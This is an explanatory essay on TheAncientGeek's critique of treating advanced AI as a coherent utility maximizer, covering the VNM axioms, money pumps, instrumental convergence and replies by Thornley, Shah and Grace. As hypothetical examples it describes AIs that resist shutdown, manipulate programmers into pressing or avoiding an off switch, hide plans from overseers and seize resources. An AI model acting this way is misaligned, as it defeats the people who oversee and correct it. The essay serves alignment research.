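# TheAncientGeek's critique of modeling advanced AI as a coherent utility maximizer

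## The argument that advanced AI will maximize a utility function

Many arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe rest on the assumption that such an AI will have a utility function and will act to maximize it. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that an agent prefers. TheAncientGeek, a commenter on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, replies that an observer can often describe an AI by a utility function even when the AI contains no such thing, and that these arguments conflate fitting such a description with containing a utility function.

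TheAncientGeek's profile lists only comments, no posts. A second account, TAG, displays the name The Ancient Geek on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for AI safety research, but the matching name alone does not prove that the accounts share an owner. The comments are short and mostly replies to other people, so they are hard to understand without the argument they criticize, which starts in decision theory.

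### Utility functions and the VNM axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains utility with the example of a traveler who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. If Cardiff has a utility of 1 and Amsterdam has a utility of 0, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff at which the traveler finds a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75, because the lottery has an expected utility of (3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) = 0.75.

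That sum, the total of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, is the lottery's expected utility. An expected utility maximizer chooses the option with the highest expected utility. This traveler would give up Bangkok for a lottery that has a 90% chance of Cardiff and an expected utility of 0.9, but not for one with a 60% chance of Cardiff.

The numbers carry only relative information. Multiplying each by 4 and adding 1 gives 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff, which predict exactly the same choices. So nothing inside the traveler needs to have the value 0.75 or 4.

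In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences allow a description of this kind. Their four conditions are now known as the VNM axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent finds at least one of them as good as the other. No pair is beyond comparison.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
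- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this stays true when the agent faces the same chance of some third outcome C in place of either one.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent always ranks options by their expected utility. This holds no matter what process produces the agent's choices. But the theorem doesn't show that any actual agent, human or artificial, will satisfy the axioms. People usually argue for that further claim using money pumps.

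### How incoherent preferences lose money

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. The simplest one works on an agent whose preferences are not transitive. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for any swap to something it prefers. It starts with A and $100. It pays a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again, but only $97. Its preferences give it no reason to stop, and after 33 rounds it has $1 left.

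No utility function fits this agent, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, besides having these preferences, the agent must be willing to trade Y for X whenever somebody offers, if it likes X at least as much as Y, for the pump to work.

Violating independence also exposes an agent to a money pump, which Yudkowsky builds in his 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* from a well-known puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, and most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires the utility of $1 million to be more than 0.9 times the utility of $5 million. The second requires it to be less, because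 45% is 0.9 times 50%, so no utilities can satisfy both preferences.

The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin flip, and Yudkowsky uses this to show how the agent's preferences lose it money. He imagines a switch that selects the gamble. Before the flip, the agent pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million option. If the coin lands the right way, the agent faces the original choice, now prefers the certain million, and pays another penny to move the switch back. It has then spent two pennies to return the switch to where it started.

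### From coherence to catastrophe

A coherence argument generalizes from cases like these. It holds that capable agents will act as expected utility maximizers because any other agent can fall into sure losses. Add some claims about what maximizers do, and the result is an argument for expecting disaster:

1. Sufficiently capable agents avoid sure losses.
2. So they act as if they had consistent utility functions.
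3. Most utility functions, pursued hard enough, favor gaining resources and resisting shutdown.
4. So an AI whose utility function is even slightly wrong could be catastrophic.

Yudkowsky made this argument in *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford on May 5, 2016. An abridged transcript, *AI Alignment*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. His first example of incoherent behavior is a person whose circular preferences among three Californian cities would cost them a lot of money in Uber rides. Once enough of this behavior is gone, he concludes, advanced agents will behave "as if they have coherent probability distributions and consistent utility functions." He also uses this conclusion to justify discussing future AI in terms of utility functions rather than Q-learning or whatever other method might train it.

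The 2017 essay describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as possible. If no reallocation of the money would save more people, an observer can describe Robert as putting a consistent price on a life. Suppose Robert funds everything that costs under $500,000 per life saved, rejects everything over $600,000, and has no options in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 both fit this behavior. Yudkowsky says explicitly that Robert need not have either figure in mind and may consider such a price taboo. The argument therefore yields what the debate calls an as-if utility function, one that an observer uses to describe behavior. TheAncientGeek's critique depends on distinguishing this from a utility function that somebody has built into the machine.

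Yudkowsky qualifies the first step in a similar way, granting that perfect coherence usually takes more computation than any agent has. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on a now little-used site for explanatory writing, therefore claims only that strong and general optimization should remove the violations of coherence that humans could predict, so that the agent looks coherent to us. Not everyone worried about AI relies on this step. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, remarks that an agent with somewhat incoherent beliefs may lose little if it never meets a clever bookmaker or declines to bet.

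Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the third step its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis that an agent with almost any final goal has reasons to pursue certain intermediate ones. If its final goal concerns the future, the agent can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to keep that goal from changing, since a later version with a different goal would work toward something else. And it has a reason to acquire matter, energy and computing power, because they are useful for nearly everything.

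A modest goal does not obviously prevent this. Bostrom considers an expected utility maximizer that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less expected utility than the last, but the agent keeps checking unless another action has a higher expected utility. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would have a reason to destroy humanity if it expected to calculate more digits that way. Bostrom adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent if extra resources are hard to acquire or rivals of similar power already hold them.

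Bostrom's reasoning starts from an agent that already has a final goal, and does not use money pumps. Yudkowsky has also argued in this order, in a numbered list of claims that the economist Caplan (2016) quoted and answered point by point. The list opens with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that high intelligence can serve more or less any goal, and then moves to instrumental convergence. The coherence argument adds a reason to think that a capable AI will be a goal-pursuing maximizer in the first place, even if nobody designed it that way.

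For the last step, the Stanford talk uses a robot told to fill a cauldron. Its utility function is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. This leaves out everything else people care about, such as whether the workshop floods or someone dies. It also gives the robot no point at which to stop. A robot that is 99% sure the cauldron is full can raise its expected utility from 0.99 to 0.999 by pouring in more water, or by building other robots to guard against its own failure. Yudkowsky borrows the scene from the film *Fantasia* and admits that fiction is not evidence, but the arithmetic alone shows that a goal that sounds small can have no natural limit.

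An off switch is hard to add. Suppose the designers change the function so that, once somebody presses a button, the robot scores 1 for suspending itself safely and 0 otherwise. If the robot puts its chance of a full cauldron at 0.95 and its chance of a safe suspension at 0.99, it expects a higher score with the button pressed, so it has a reason to press it or to trick the programmers into pressing it. If the two numbers are swapped, it has a reason to keep everyone away from the button. Yudkowsky and colleagues tried adding a correction that makes the two cases equally attractive, but the robot then acts as though nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to keep the button connected. In 2016 MIRI counted this as an open problem.

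The same talk describes an AI that its programmers build to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can do this only by making people happy. When it grows more capable, it considers injecting people with heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for drugs. It then looks for ways to make the brain produce its own opiates, works out that the programmers would object, and hides its plans. At the extreme, it fills the galaxies within reach with microscopic smiling faces. Yudkowsky presents this as a fable, not as the most likely outcome. On this view, the error is fatal because of how human values are structured. In *Value is Fragile*, an essay in the collection Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that there is more than one value whose loss, even by itself, would leave the future worthless. One example is a universe where an AI discovers and builds wonderful things but nobody is conscious to enjoy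 them.

### chaosmage's objection

On March 16, 2017, the LessWrong user chaosmage, who had watched the Stanford talk, asked whether the reasoning went wrong near the start. *Could utility functions be for narrow AI only* (chaosmage, 2017) reduces the coherence part of the argument to three claims. The first is that an agent that makes incoherent decisions behaves foolishly. The second is that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, should not behave foolishly, so its decisions must be coherent. The third is that making coherent decisions is the same as having a utility function. chaosmage accepts the first and third claims but doubts the second.

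The main evidence is biological. Humans are the most intelligent animals and, chaosmage argues, the least coherent. Apes are easier to predict than people, cats easier than apes, and earthworms easier still. Human success seems to depend on some folly, as when people paddled canoes past the horizon and most died, but a few found islands. chaosmage also objects that an AI with one fixed goal would come into conflict with nearly everyone else, and could not join the kind of institution that makes a group of people cleverer than its members. chaosmage agrees that somebody could build a paperclip maximizer and that it might be unstoppable, but would call it a narrow AI, not a general one.

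Much of this conflates being predictable with having preferences that satisfy the VNM axioms, which are two different meanings of coherence. An earthworm is easy to predict, but that does not show that its preferences satisfy the axioms. Oscar_Cunningham, replying under chaosmage's post, describes the Sphex wasp, which drags a paralyzed insect to its nest, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. If an experimenter meanwhile moves the insect a few inches, the wasp drags it back and inspects the nest again, by some accounts endlessly. The wasp appears to maximize the survival of its young but is following a fixed routine.

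Utility maximizers can also behave in more varied ways than the post allows. Oscar_Cunningham imagines a shopper who may take ten pieces of fruit and whose utility is the square root of the number of apples plus the square root of the number of oranges. Ten apples score about 3.16, while five of each score about 4.47, so the shopper takes a mix. A maximizer will also experiment when it expects doing so to increase its utility, and two maximizers with different goals can trade when both benefit. These replies weaken chaosmage's case that general intelligence needs incoherence, but leave open whether an AGI must be coherent.

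TheAncientGeek's fullest comment on utility functions appears in the same thread. It disputes the claim, which chaosmage had not challenged, that deciding coherently means *having* a utility function.

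## Describing an AI by a utility function and building one into it

TheAncientGeek's comment under chaosmage's post starts from what it calls an "endemic confusion" between map and territory, LessWrong's shorthand for the difference between a description and the thing described. Here the map is an as-if utility function, and the territory is a built-in one, a part of the system that "makes certain things happen." Put in order, the argument has four steps:

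1. A system can behave as if it were maximizing a utility function without containing one.
2. So its behavior does not prove that anybody has put a goal into it.
3. A description that gets the inside wrong can still predict ordinary behavior, but it may fail in unusual circumstances.
4. Correcting an AI's utility function can make it safe only if it has one to correct.

### The chess program and the kettle

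An observer can describe a chess program as a general problem-solver that training has narrowed to chess, with a utility function that makes winning its goal. But a programmer may have coded it for chess from the start. In that case it can't do anything else, and it doesn't need a reward channel. A reward channel is a signal that scores a learning system's behavior so that the system learns to do more of what scores well. Watching the program play would not show which kind it was.

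The chess example is imperfect because a program can lack a reward channel and still have a utility function. Traditional chess programs use a formula to score board positions, for instance by counting pieces, and choose moves that lead to high scores. That formula is a limited, built-in utility function. It scores only board positions, so it gives the program no reason to stop its owner from unplugging it. A program that looked up every move in a table would have suited TheAncientGeek's purpose better, since it would contain no scores.

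TheAncientGeek uses a kettle to show why a device's internal workings matter even when two descriptions both fit its behavior. He imagines that all appliances consist of Ultronium, a substance that can take any shape, and that a gadget called a Veeblefetzer holds each lump of it in the form of a kettle or a toaster. As long as an ordinary kettle boils water, its owner can think of it as Ultronium plus a Veeblefetzer without making a mistake. But if the Veeblefetzer failed, an Ultronium kettle could turn into a toaster or a spice rack, which an ordinary kettle can't do however badly it breaks.

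In this analogy, Ultronium is general intelligence and the Veeblefetzer is the utility function that directs it. Someone who pictures the chess program this way will worry that a faulty goal could direct its general intelligence at something other than chess. That worry doesn't apply if the program can only play chess, because it then has no general intelligence to direct.

TheAncientGeek likens the outside view to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance," which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett also used a chess computer as an example. An opponent who can't follow the code can still predict the computer's next move by working out what a good move would be. But this assumes the computer is working properly. To predict what it will do when it malfunctions, the opponent has to know how it works.

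The analogy is weaker for an AGI. A kettle has one use and the chess program has one skill, but an AGI can by definition do many things, so it resembles Ultronium more than the chess program does. The kettle example shows that people can wrongly imagine a general system behind a narrow one, but not that a truly general system would have nothing steering it or that the steering would never fail.

### A robot, a wasp and a shopper

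In 2011, the LessWrong user Yvain had already published a better example than the chess program, *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. The robot rolls forward, scans its surroundings with a camera, and fires a laser at any area that looks blue enough. Anyone watching would say its goal is to get rid of blue things. But when a gray projector casts a blue hologram, the robot keeps firing through the hologram and ignores the projector. With a color-inverting lens, it shoots yellow things. Adding a module with human-level intelligence and teaching it how holograms work doesn't change the robot's behavior, because the robot still runs the same code.

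Yvain concludes that the robot is a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer." An observer could still describe it as a utility-maximizer by adding exceptions for holograms and lenses, but Yvain compares that to overfitting a curve.

In the comments, the LessWrong user Wei Dai proposed a second robot that behaves the same way but has a utility function. It models the world as a flat grid of colored cells, gives blue cells negative utility, and always predicts that a blue cell will change color when the laser hits it. An engineer could not tell the two robots apart by watching them, but could do so by altering them. If the engineer corrected the second robot's predictions about holograms, it would no longer have a reason to fire at them. Giving Yvain's robot the same information would not change what it does. The two robots support TheAncientGeek's point better than the kettle does, because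 they behave identically and only one has a built-in utility function.

Oscar_Cunningham's Sphex wasp, which inspects its nest again whenever an experimenter moves its prey, is a natural version of Yvain's robot. "Ensure the survival of the young" describes the wasp well until the experimenter steps in. A function that gives 1 for carrying out the routine and 0 for anything else would always fit the wasp's behavior, but it would only restate the routine. The forum post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* describes how to build such a function for any system. The function scores an action 1 if the system would take it after a given history and 0 otherwise, so the system maximizes the function whatever it does. But to write the function down, the observer must already know everything the system would do.

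The shopper is different because Oscar_Cunningham stipulates the utility function, √apples + √oranges. Each extra apple or orange adds less than the last one of its kind, so the shopper ends up with five of each. With nine apples in the bag, for example, a tenth adds about 0.16, while a first orange adds 1.

Another shopper just follows the rule "take equal numbers of each" and also leaves with five apples and five oranges. We can tell the two apart if the stall has only two oranges left. The maximizer then takes both oranges and eight apples, which scores 4.24. The rule-follower takes two of each, which would score only 2.83, but the rule-follower doesn't use the score to decide.

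### When erratic behavior hides a utility function

An observer can also wrongly conclude that a system has no built-in utility function. TheAncientGeek points out that a complex utility function could tell a system to "seek variety," or to occasionally change some of its lesser goals. Such a system might look aimless even though its utility function caused everything it did. This weakens chaosmage's argument from human behavior, since people's inconsistency would not prove that they lack utility functions.

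Yudkowsky agrees that utility functions can be complicated. In *Fake Utility Functions* he complains about people who keep proposing one incredibly simple function as all a superintelligence needs.

The converse case also makes things harder for TheAncientGeek. If messy behavior is compatible with a built-in utility function, then messy behavior can't prove that an AI lacks one, and somebody has to look inside the AI to find out. TheAncientGeek says that predicting a black box under all circumstances takes a "fully accurate picture" of what goes on in it, and nobody has such a picture of a human brain.

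### The exchange with denimalpaca

Another commenter, denimalpaca, thought chaosmage was wrong to look for a single utility function, since humans may have many. One might take a baby from sitting to crawling to walking. Once the baby can walk, that function is no longer needed, and walking becomes an action that other utility functions can use. TheAncientGeek replied that one could model people as having several utility functions, or changing ones, or "give up on the whole idea." There are several ways to model people like this, all a bit contrived, which TheAncientGeek takes as a hint that nothing in people corresponds to the model.

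TheAncientGeek also compares changing utility functions to Ptolemy's epicycles, and credits the comparison to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In Ptolemy's astronomy, planets move on small circles that move around larger ones, and an astronomer can account for an observation that doesn't fit by adding another circle. Similarly, if a woman who has saved for years to buy a house suddenly spends the money on a boat, a modeler can say that her utility function has changed. If the modeler can say this after any change of behavior, no behavior could count against the model.

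Lumifer had already raised a similar worry with Dagon, who thinks of people as having a utility function at any given moment, but one that changes over time. Lumifer asked what use the model was if nobody can estimate the function well and it can change at any time.

denimalpaca's example is not as empty as that. It implies that a particular drive should fade once the baby can walk, and observation could prove this wrong. Changing utility functions turn into epicycles only if the modeler adds them after the fact. TheAncientGeek's converse case also allows for a built-in function that revises its own lower-level goals, so a contrived model can't be more than a hint that there is nothing behind it.

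denimalpaca asked twice whether there is any other way to guide an agent toward a goal. TheAncientGeek answered by asking what kind of utility function a goal implies. If "having a utility function" just means behaving in a goal-directed way, then every goal-directed AI has one by definition, and nothing interesting follows. A broad definition causes similar trouble. It makes it true that the AI has a utility function, but the safety argument needs a further claim, that making an AI safe comes down to making its utility function safe. That claim holds only on a narrow definition, where the function is a separate part that somebody can reprogram. TheAncientGeek adds that organisms and neural networks have no such part, which is a claim about real designs and needs its own evidence.

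This is the best argument in the exchange, but it doesn't give the example denimalpaca asked for. The commenter username2 had already described one in the thread, a procedure that optimizes for one characteristic and then, among the options that tie for best, for another. For example, a courier might choose the safest route and use speed only to break ties. The courier clearly has goals, but this way of choosing violates the continuity axiom. If safety and speed can both vary continuously, no rule that gives each route a single number will reproduce the courier's ranking.

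denimalpaca then offered a definition common in AI: a utility function is a mapping u: E → R, where E is the set of all possible states and R is the real numbers. TheAncientGeek objected that an actual AI couldn't have such a thing, for one reason because "you can't compute the reals." This objection fails. No computer can calculate every real number, but a function can satisfy the definition without using them all. The function that Yudkowsky gives his cauldron-filling robot uses only 0 and 1. A program can also compare options with rounded numbers, as software does all the time.

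TheAncientGeek's other, better objection is that the definition is abstract and leaves out what utility functions are for. A table in an economist's notebook can satisfy it, and so can the code that selects a robot's next move, so we can't use the definition, though rigorous, to determine whether an AI contains a utility function. When denimalpaca suggested reading a textbook, TheAncientGeek answered that AI researchers may well have a stable definition, but that writing from MIRI and LessWrong depends on shifting ones.

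### Whether MIRI and LessWrong shifted definitions

TheAncientGeek quotes no examples, which weakens a charge about other people's wording, but MIRI's transcript of the Stanford talk that prompted the thread contains some. Yudkowsky opens by dismissing Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics because "they're not a utility function, and what we need is a utility function." This treats a utility function as something that designers supply. After the money pumps, he concludes that advanced agents will behave *as if* they have one. In the next part of the talk, he is "giving our advanced agent a utility function" for filling the cauldron, and he talks about designers putting a piece of human values "into the robot." His attempts to add an off switch all work by rewriting or combining utility functions. So he does move from as-if functions to built-in ones, without arguing for the move.

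This weakens the proposed remedies more than the warning. An AI that reliably behaved as if it were maximizing the chance of a full cauldron would flood the workshop whether or not its code contained a utility function. But if the function exists only in an observer's description, an engineer can't make the AI safe by replacing that function with a better one. TheAncientGeek's long comment ends with this point. The kettle argument also somewhat weakens the warning, because an as-if description that fits an AI's behavior in ordinary conditions may not fit reliably in others.

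Some of MIRI's writing is more explicit. A footnote in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* defines an advanced AI's goal system as "a future AI goal architecture realized by a utility function." It excludes today's reinforcement learning agents, whose only goal is to maximize reward. The definition clearly refers to a utility function built into the AI rather than an as-if function, but it also limits the argument to AIs with that architecture.

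LessWrong's record is mixed too. Yvain had drawn much the same distinction there six years before chaosmage's post. In the thread on that post, Oscar_Cunningham wrote that, according to the VNM theorem, an AGI "has to have a utility function," even if its builders create one "by accident." Lumifer objected that the theorem shows only that, if the AGI obeys the axioms, a function describing its preferences exists mathematically. The AGI may not know that function or be able to calculate it. "That's what I meant," Oscar_Cunningham replied, so a single objection was enough to correct the slip. Later, *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separated claims about AGI and superintelligence from claims about human preferences, and acknowledged that one can trivially model seemingly anything as a utility maximizer. TheAncientGeek is right that some of this writing is ambiguous, but goes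 too far in suggesting that all of it depends on ambiguity.

### Defenses of the model

Gordon Seidoh Worley, who had the same doubts as chaosmage after hearing the talk, accepts that an AGI may not contain a utility function but defends studying utility functions. They are well-defined mathematical objects, so researchers can reason about them precisely and find problems that a looser model would make easy to miss. In the off-switch problem, for example, researchers needed a precise formula to discover why balancing the robot's two utilities fails.

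Worley added that utility functions are a simpler special case of preferences, so a control method that fails on agents with utility functions can't work on every kind of agent. chaosmage replied that Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim in the talk that sufficiently advanced agents *will* behave as if they have utility functions. Worley basically agreed with Yudkowsky but was less confident that utility functions are always the right model, and held that any solution must at least work for agents that have them.

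That is right for a method that has to control any agent, so maximizers are a useful stress test. But a method that fails on maximizers might still work on another kind of AI, which may be the kind that somebody builds. For example, an ordinary power switch is enough to control a chess program that scores only board positions.

In the same thread, James_Miller cares most about whether it is useful to model people as having utility functions, and less about what is inside them. Another commenter, WhySpace, compares MIRI to economists, who treat people as idealized rational agents because such agents are much easier to reason about. In the LessWrong discussion *to what degree do we have goals*, one commenter doubts that this helps much with real people, arguing that an explicit utility function for an actual person is just as intractable to work with as all the rules behind that person's behavior.

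TheAncientGeek accepts Miller's test, telling denimalpaca that the question is "whether these models are known to be useful." In another exchange, in *All of TheAncientGeek's Comments + Replies*, TheAncientGeek says that people usually treat accurate prediction as a proxy for matching reality, because nobody can step outside their own map to compare it with the territory. By this standard, if a reasonably simple utility function kept predicting an AI's behavior correctly in new and strange situations, that would be some evidence that the AI contained something like it. TheAncientGeek is therefore closer to Miller than the map-and-territory language suggests. The remaining dispute is over how far outside familiar conditions the predictions would hold.

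Later defenders of the catastrophe argument claim that a powerful agent will be approximately well described as an expected utility maximizer, not that it will have an explicit utility function from the start. On their account, an AI may begin with conflicting desires, like a child who acts on whichever feeling is strongest, and so often undo its own work. As it gets better at long-term planning, it resolves more of these conflicts, and its behavior fits a single utility function more closely. Adults have gone further in this direction than children but are still far from being general maximizers. The defenders therefore say that human inconsistency is weak evidence about systems that plan much better than humans do.

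This version avoids the charge of shifting definitions because it needs only an as-if utility function throughout. But it no longer assumes that an AI pursues a fixed and faulty goal from the moment it starts running, so people might be able to shape its values along the way. It also needs a reason to think that greater capability leads to a more informative utility function than the one that merely restates the wasp's routine. Its defenders often cite the coherence theorems as that reason.

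## Whether coherence theorems show that an AI will pursue goals

The argument from coherence theorems works only if a capable AI satisfies the VNM axioms or comes close. In 2015 a LessWrong commenter asked why anyone would expect an AI to obey these axioms unless somebody had designed it to. The comment appeared under *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore. Loosemore argued that predictions of disaster assume one particular design, built around an expected utility function, and that nobody had come close to making a general intelligence that way.

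TheAncientGeek's long comment on utility functions doesn't mention the axioms, but whether capable AIs must satisfy them is important to the critique. If they all had to, they would all behave like maximizers, and it would matter less whether any of them contained a utility function.

The 2015 thread also contains an example similar to the chess program that scores only board positions. We can describe Google Maps as having a utility function that gives shorter routes higher numbers, but it won't blackmail the president into building a road that would shorten a trip.

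### Two rules that break the axioms

Under chaosmage's post, Oscar_Cunningham proposed defining "coherent" as satisfying the VNM axioms, so that the VNM theorem proves that coherent agents have utility functions. Lumifer called this an uninteresting tautology. That understates the theorem's value, since the axioms don't refer to utilities and the connection had to be proved. But Lumifer is right that this definition doesn't establish whether any real agent is coherent.

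Oscar_Cunningham then asked which axiom it would be an advantage to violate. Lumifer compared this to asking why people don't use Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can fully carry out. An agent may fall short of an ideal that is too hard to reach, even if falling short gives it no advantage.

username2 gave a more direct answer in the same thread, after another user, tristanm, wrote that it would be "really weird" for an agent not to satisfy such simple axioms. One of username2's two counterexamples is a rule from finance called value at risk. Line up a gamble's possible outcomes from worst to best, look at the one 5% of the way up, and choose the gamble where that outcome is best.

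Suppose an investor who follows this rule can have a sure $50 or a gamble with a 4% chance of nothing and a 96% chance of $100. The gamble's 5% outcome is $100, so the investor takes the gamble. Now add a 2% chance that the bank fails and pays nothing either way. The gamble's chance of paying nothing rises to 5.92%, so its 5% outcome falls to zero, while the other option's stays at $50. The investor switches, even though the bank's failure affects both options equally, which violates independence. The rule also violates continuity, because every lottery between $100 and nothing has a 5% outcome of either $100 or nothing, so none is exactly as good as $50.

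The switch exposes the investor to the same kind of money pump as Yudkowsky's coin flip, except that news of the bank takes the place of the coin. username2 agreed that it isn't hard to argue against this rule.

The other counterexample, the courier who uses speed only to break ties on safety, is harder to fault. The courier violates continuity by treating any chance of a dangerous route as worse than a safe but slow one, and would therefore accept an hour's delay to avoid even a one-in-a-trillion risk. That may be foolish, but it isn't a sure loss, since the courier gets a little more safety in return. Nobody has found a money pump that inflicts a sure loss on every agent that violates continuity.

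So avoiding sure losses isn't enough to make an agent an expected utility maximizer. But this may not matter much in practice, because real routes almost never tie exactly on safety. The courier will nearly always choose like someone who maximizes safety and ignores speed. An AI with preferences like the courier's could be just as single-minded as the AIs in Yudkowsky's examples.

### Thornley's case against completeness

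Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks, because an agent that always has to choose something can still have incomplete preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley explained why in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Suppose someone can have either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album and doesn't prefer either one. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. It might well not, in which case they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

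An agent starts with the egg (A). It prefers A to the egg minus a dollar (A−), but has a gap between the album (B) and each of them. It may swap A for B, since it doesn't prefer A to B, and then swap B for A−, since it doesn't prefer B to A−. It then has the same egg it started with and a dollar less.

In the circular money pump, the agent wanted to make every trade, but here its preferences don't require it to accept either swap. It can protect itself by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, it refuses to swap B for A−. This refusal doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B.

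Thornley proves that this rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can think ahead. Suppose the rule forbids X, because X is worse than A, and leaves only Y, which the agent likes less than X. Then Y is also worse than A. Everything the agent could get by giving up A was worse than A, so an agent that thinks ahead would have kept A.

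Such an agent avoids the pump, but its preferences are still incomplete, so no utility function over these options can represent them. Thornley also reviewed the theorems cited in coherence arguments and found none showing that an agent that avoids such losses must maximize expected utility. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that an agent acts like an expected utility maximizer if no alternative to its policy is better in every situation, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

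Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered with a small theorem. If an agent puts a price on every swap between possible worlds, and no series of swaps can return it to the world it started in with less money, then its preferences can't be circular. The theorem does derive a fact about preferences from avoiding losses. But it assumes complete preferences, as Shah acknowledged, because the agent has a price for every swap. It also rules out only circular preferences, and the VNM axioms require more than that.

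Another critic said they wouldn't use Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem. Thornley replied that the premise is false whatever we call the theorems. This is right, because the coherence argument needs a particular result that neither critic supplied.

However, incomplete preferences don't make an AI safe. An agent that can't rank the egg against the album may still prefer both to being switched off. After it has swapped A for B, it also refuses A−, as an agent that had always preferred B would. Thornley's argument removes one reason to expect maximizers, but there are still reasons to worry about agents that resemble them.

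### Utility functions that predict nothing

In a different sense, even Thornley's agent maximizes a utility function. Shah's post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* shows how to fit a utility function to any system, including this agent. The agent has no utility function over eggs and albums, but it has one over complete histories of what happened and what it did.

Shah gives the examples of a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Both maximize expected utility in this sense, and there is no particular way to exploit either, but neither pursues a goal in any ordinary sense. The VNM axioms do little to exclude such cases, because most of the axioms concern lotteries. If we look only at what an agent did, with no chance involved, they require only a consistent ranking, and we can always supply one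 by putting what the agent did above what it didn't do.

Shah argues that a twitching robot could be intelligent, because some part of it might predict the future very accurately without those predictions affecting what it does. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine. But then the reason to expect an AI to have goals is a fact about the people who build it, not a theorem about intelligence.

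This also affects the claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. Suppose a function gives 1 to good histories and 0 to bad ones, but mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The only harm from this small error is a sore toe. The examples that end in catastrophe involve much broader mistakes, such as being wrong about whether people care that their experiences are real.

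Shah does expect an AI to pursue goals if it contains an explicit utility function and maximizes it, because a function that somebody can write down is probably fairly simple. TheAncientGeek draws a similar distinction between built-in and as-if utility functions. We could learn a lot about an AI's behavior from a built-in function, but nothing from an as-if function, because we can always construct one.

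### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks people draw too much from Shah's argument. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, points out that coherence can make some behavior more likely without making any behavior impossible. She also argues that an agent whose actual preferences conflict has a reason to change, even if some utility function fits everything it has done so far.

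She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars are behaving identically, but the arguing couple will probably drive off once they agree on where to go.

Her more realistic example is an assistant program buying its owner a gym membership. It offers $5 a week, agrees to pay $7 for a membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for evening access plus classes that its owner can't attend. A utility function that rewards agreeing to things would fit this behavior. But if the program wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards. The program or its makers may fix this, or it may lose out to a program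 that wastes less.

Grace expects such changes to leave an agent with roughly the goals it began with. If a creature doesn't care whether it trades ten blue balls or fifteen for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. It then pursues much the same things with less waste, so it becomes more goal-directed. An agent is unlikely to end up with a utility function that only rewards twitching.

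This is the most convincing defense of the coherence argument, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Grace says that we don't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, that it evidently hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and that it may not apply at all to a creature with nothing like preferences. In the discussion that followed, Shah largely agreed that an agent with weak goals could develop stronger ones in this way, but he still saw no theorem showing that an intelligent agent must have goals.

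Grace's defense also partly supports TheAncientGeek's critique, because it depends on what is inside the agent. One commenter objected that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to have such internal preferences, and compared expected utility to health points in a video game. We can prove that more health points are always better in certain games, but a doctor who tries to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible will not learn how livers work. Another commenter replied that a proven system of health points would still help doctors decide which patients to treat first. Both are right, because a rough score can help us predict what an agent will do without helping us repair it, and TheAncientGeek's long comment is about repair.

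### Whether an AI would make itself a maximizer

In 2022 a commenter on LessWrong argued that an AGI that wasn't a utility maximizer would make more progress toward its goals if it turned itself into one. The commenter allowed three exceptions:

- The AGI has a goal of not being a utility maximizer.
- It has a goal of not modifying itself.
- It expects other powerful agents to treat it better if it isn't one.

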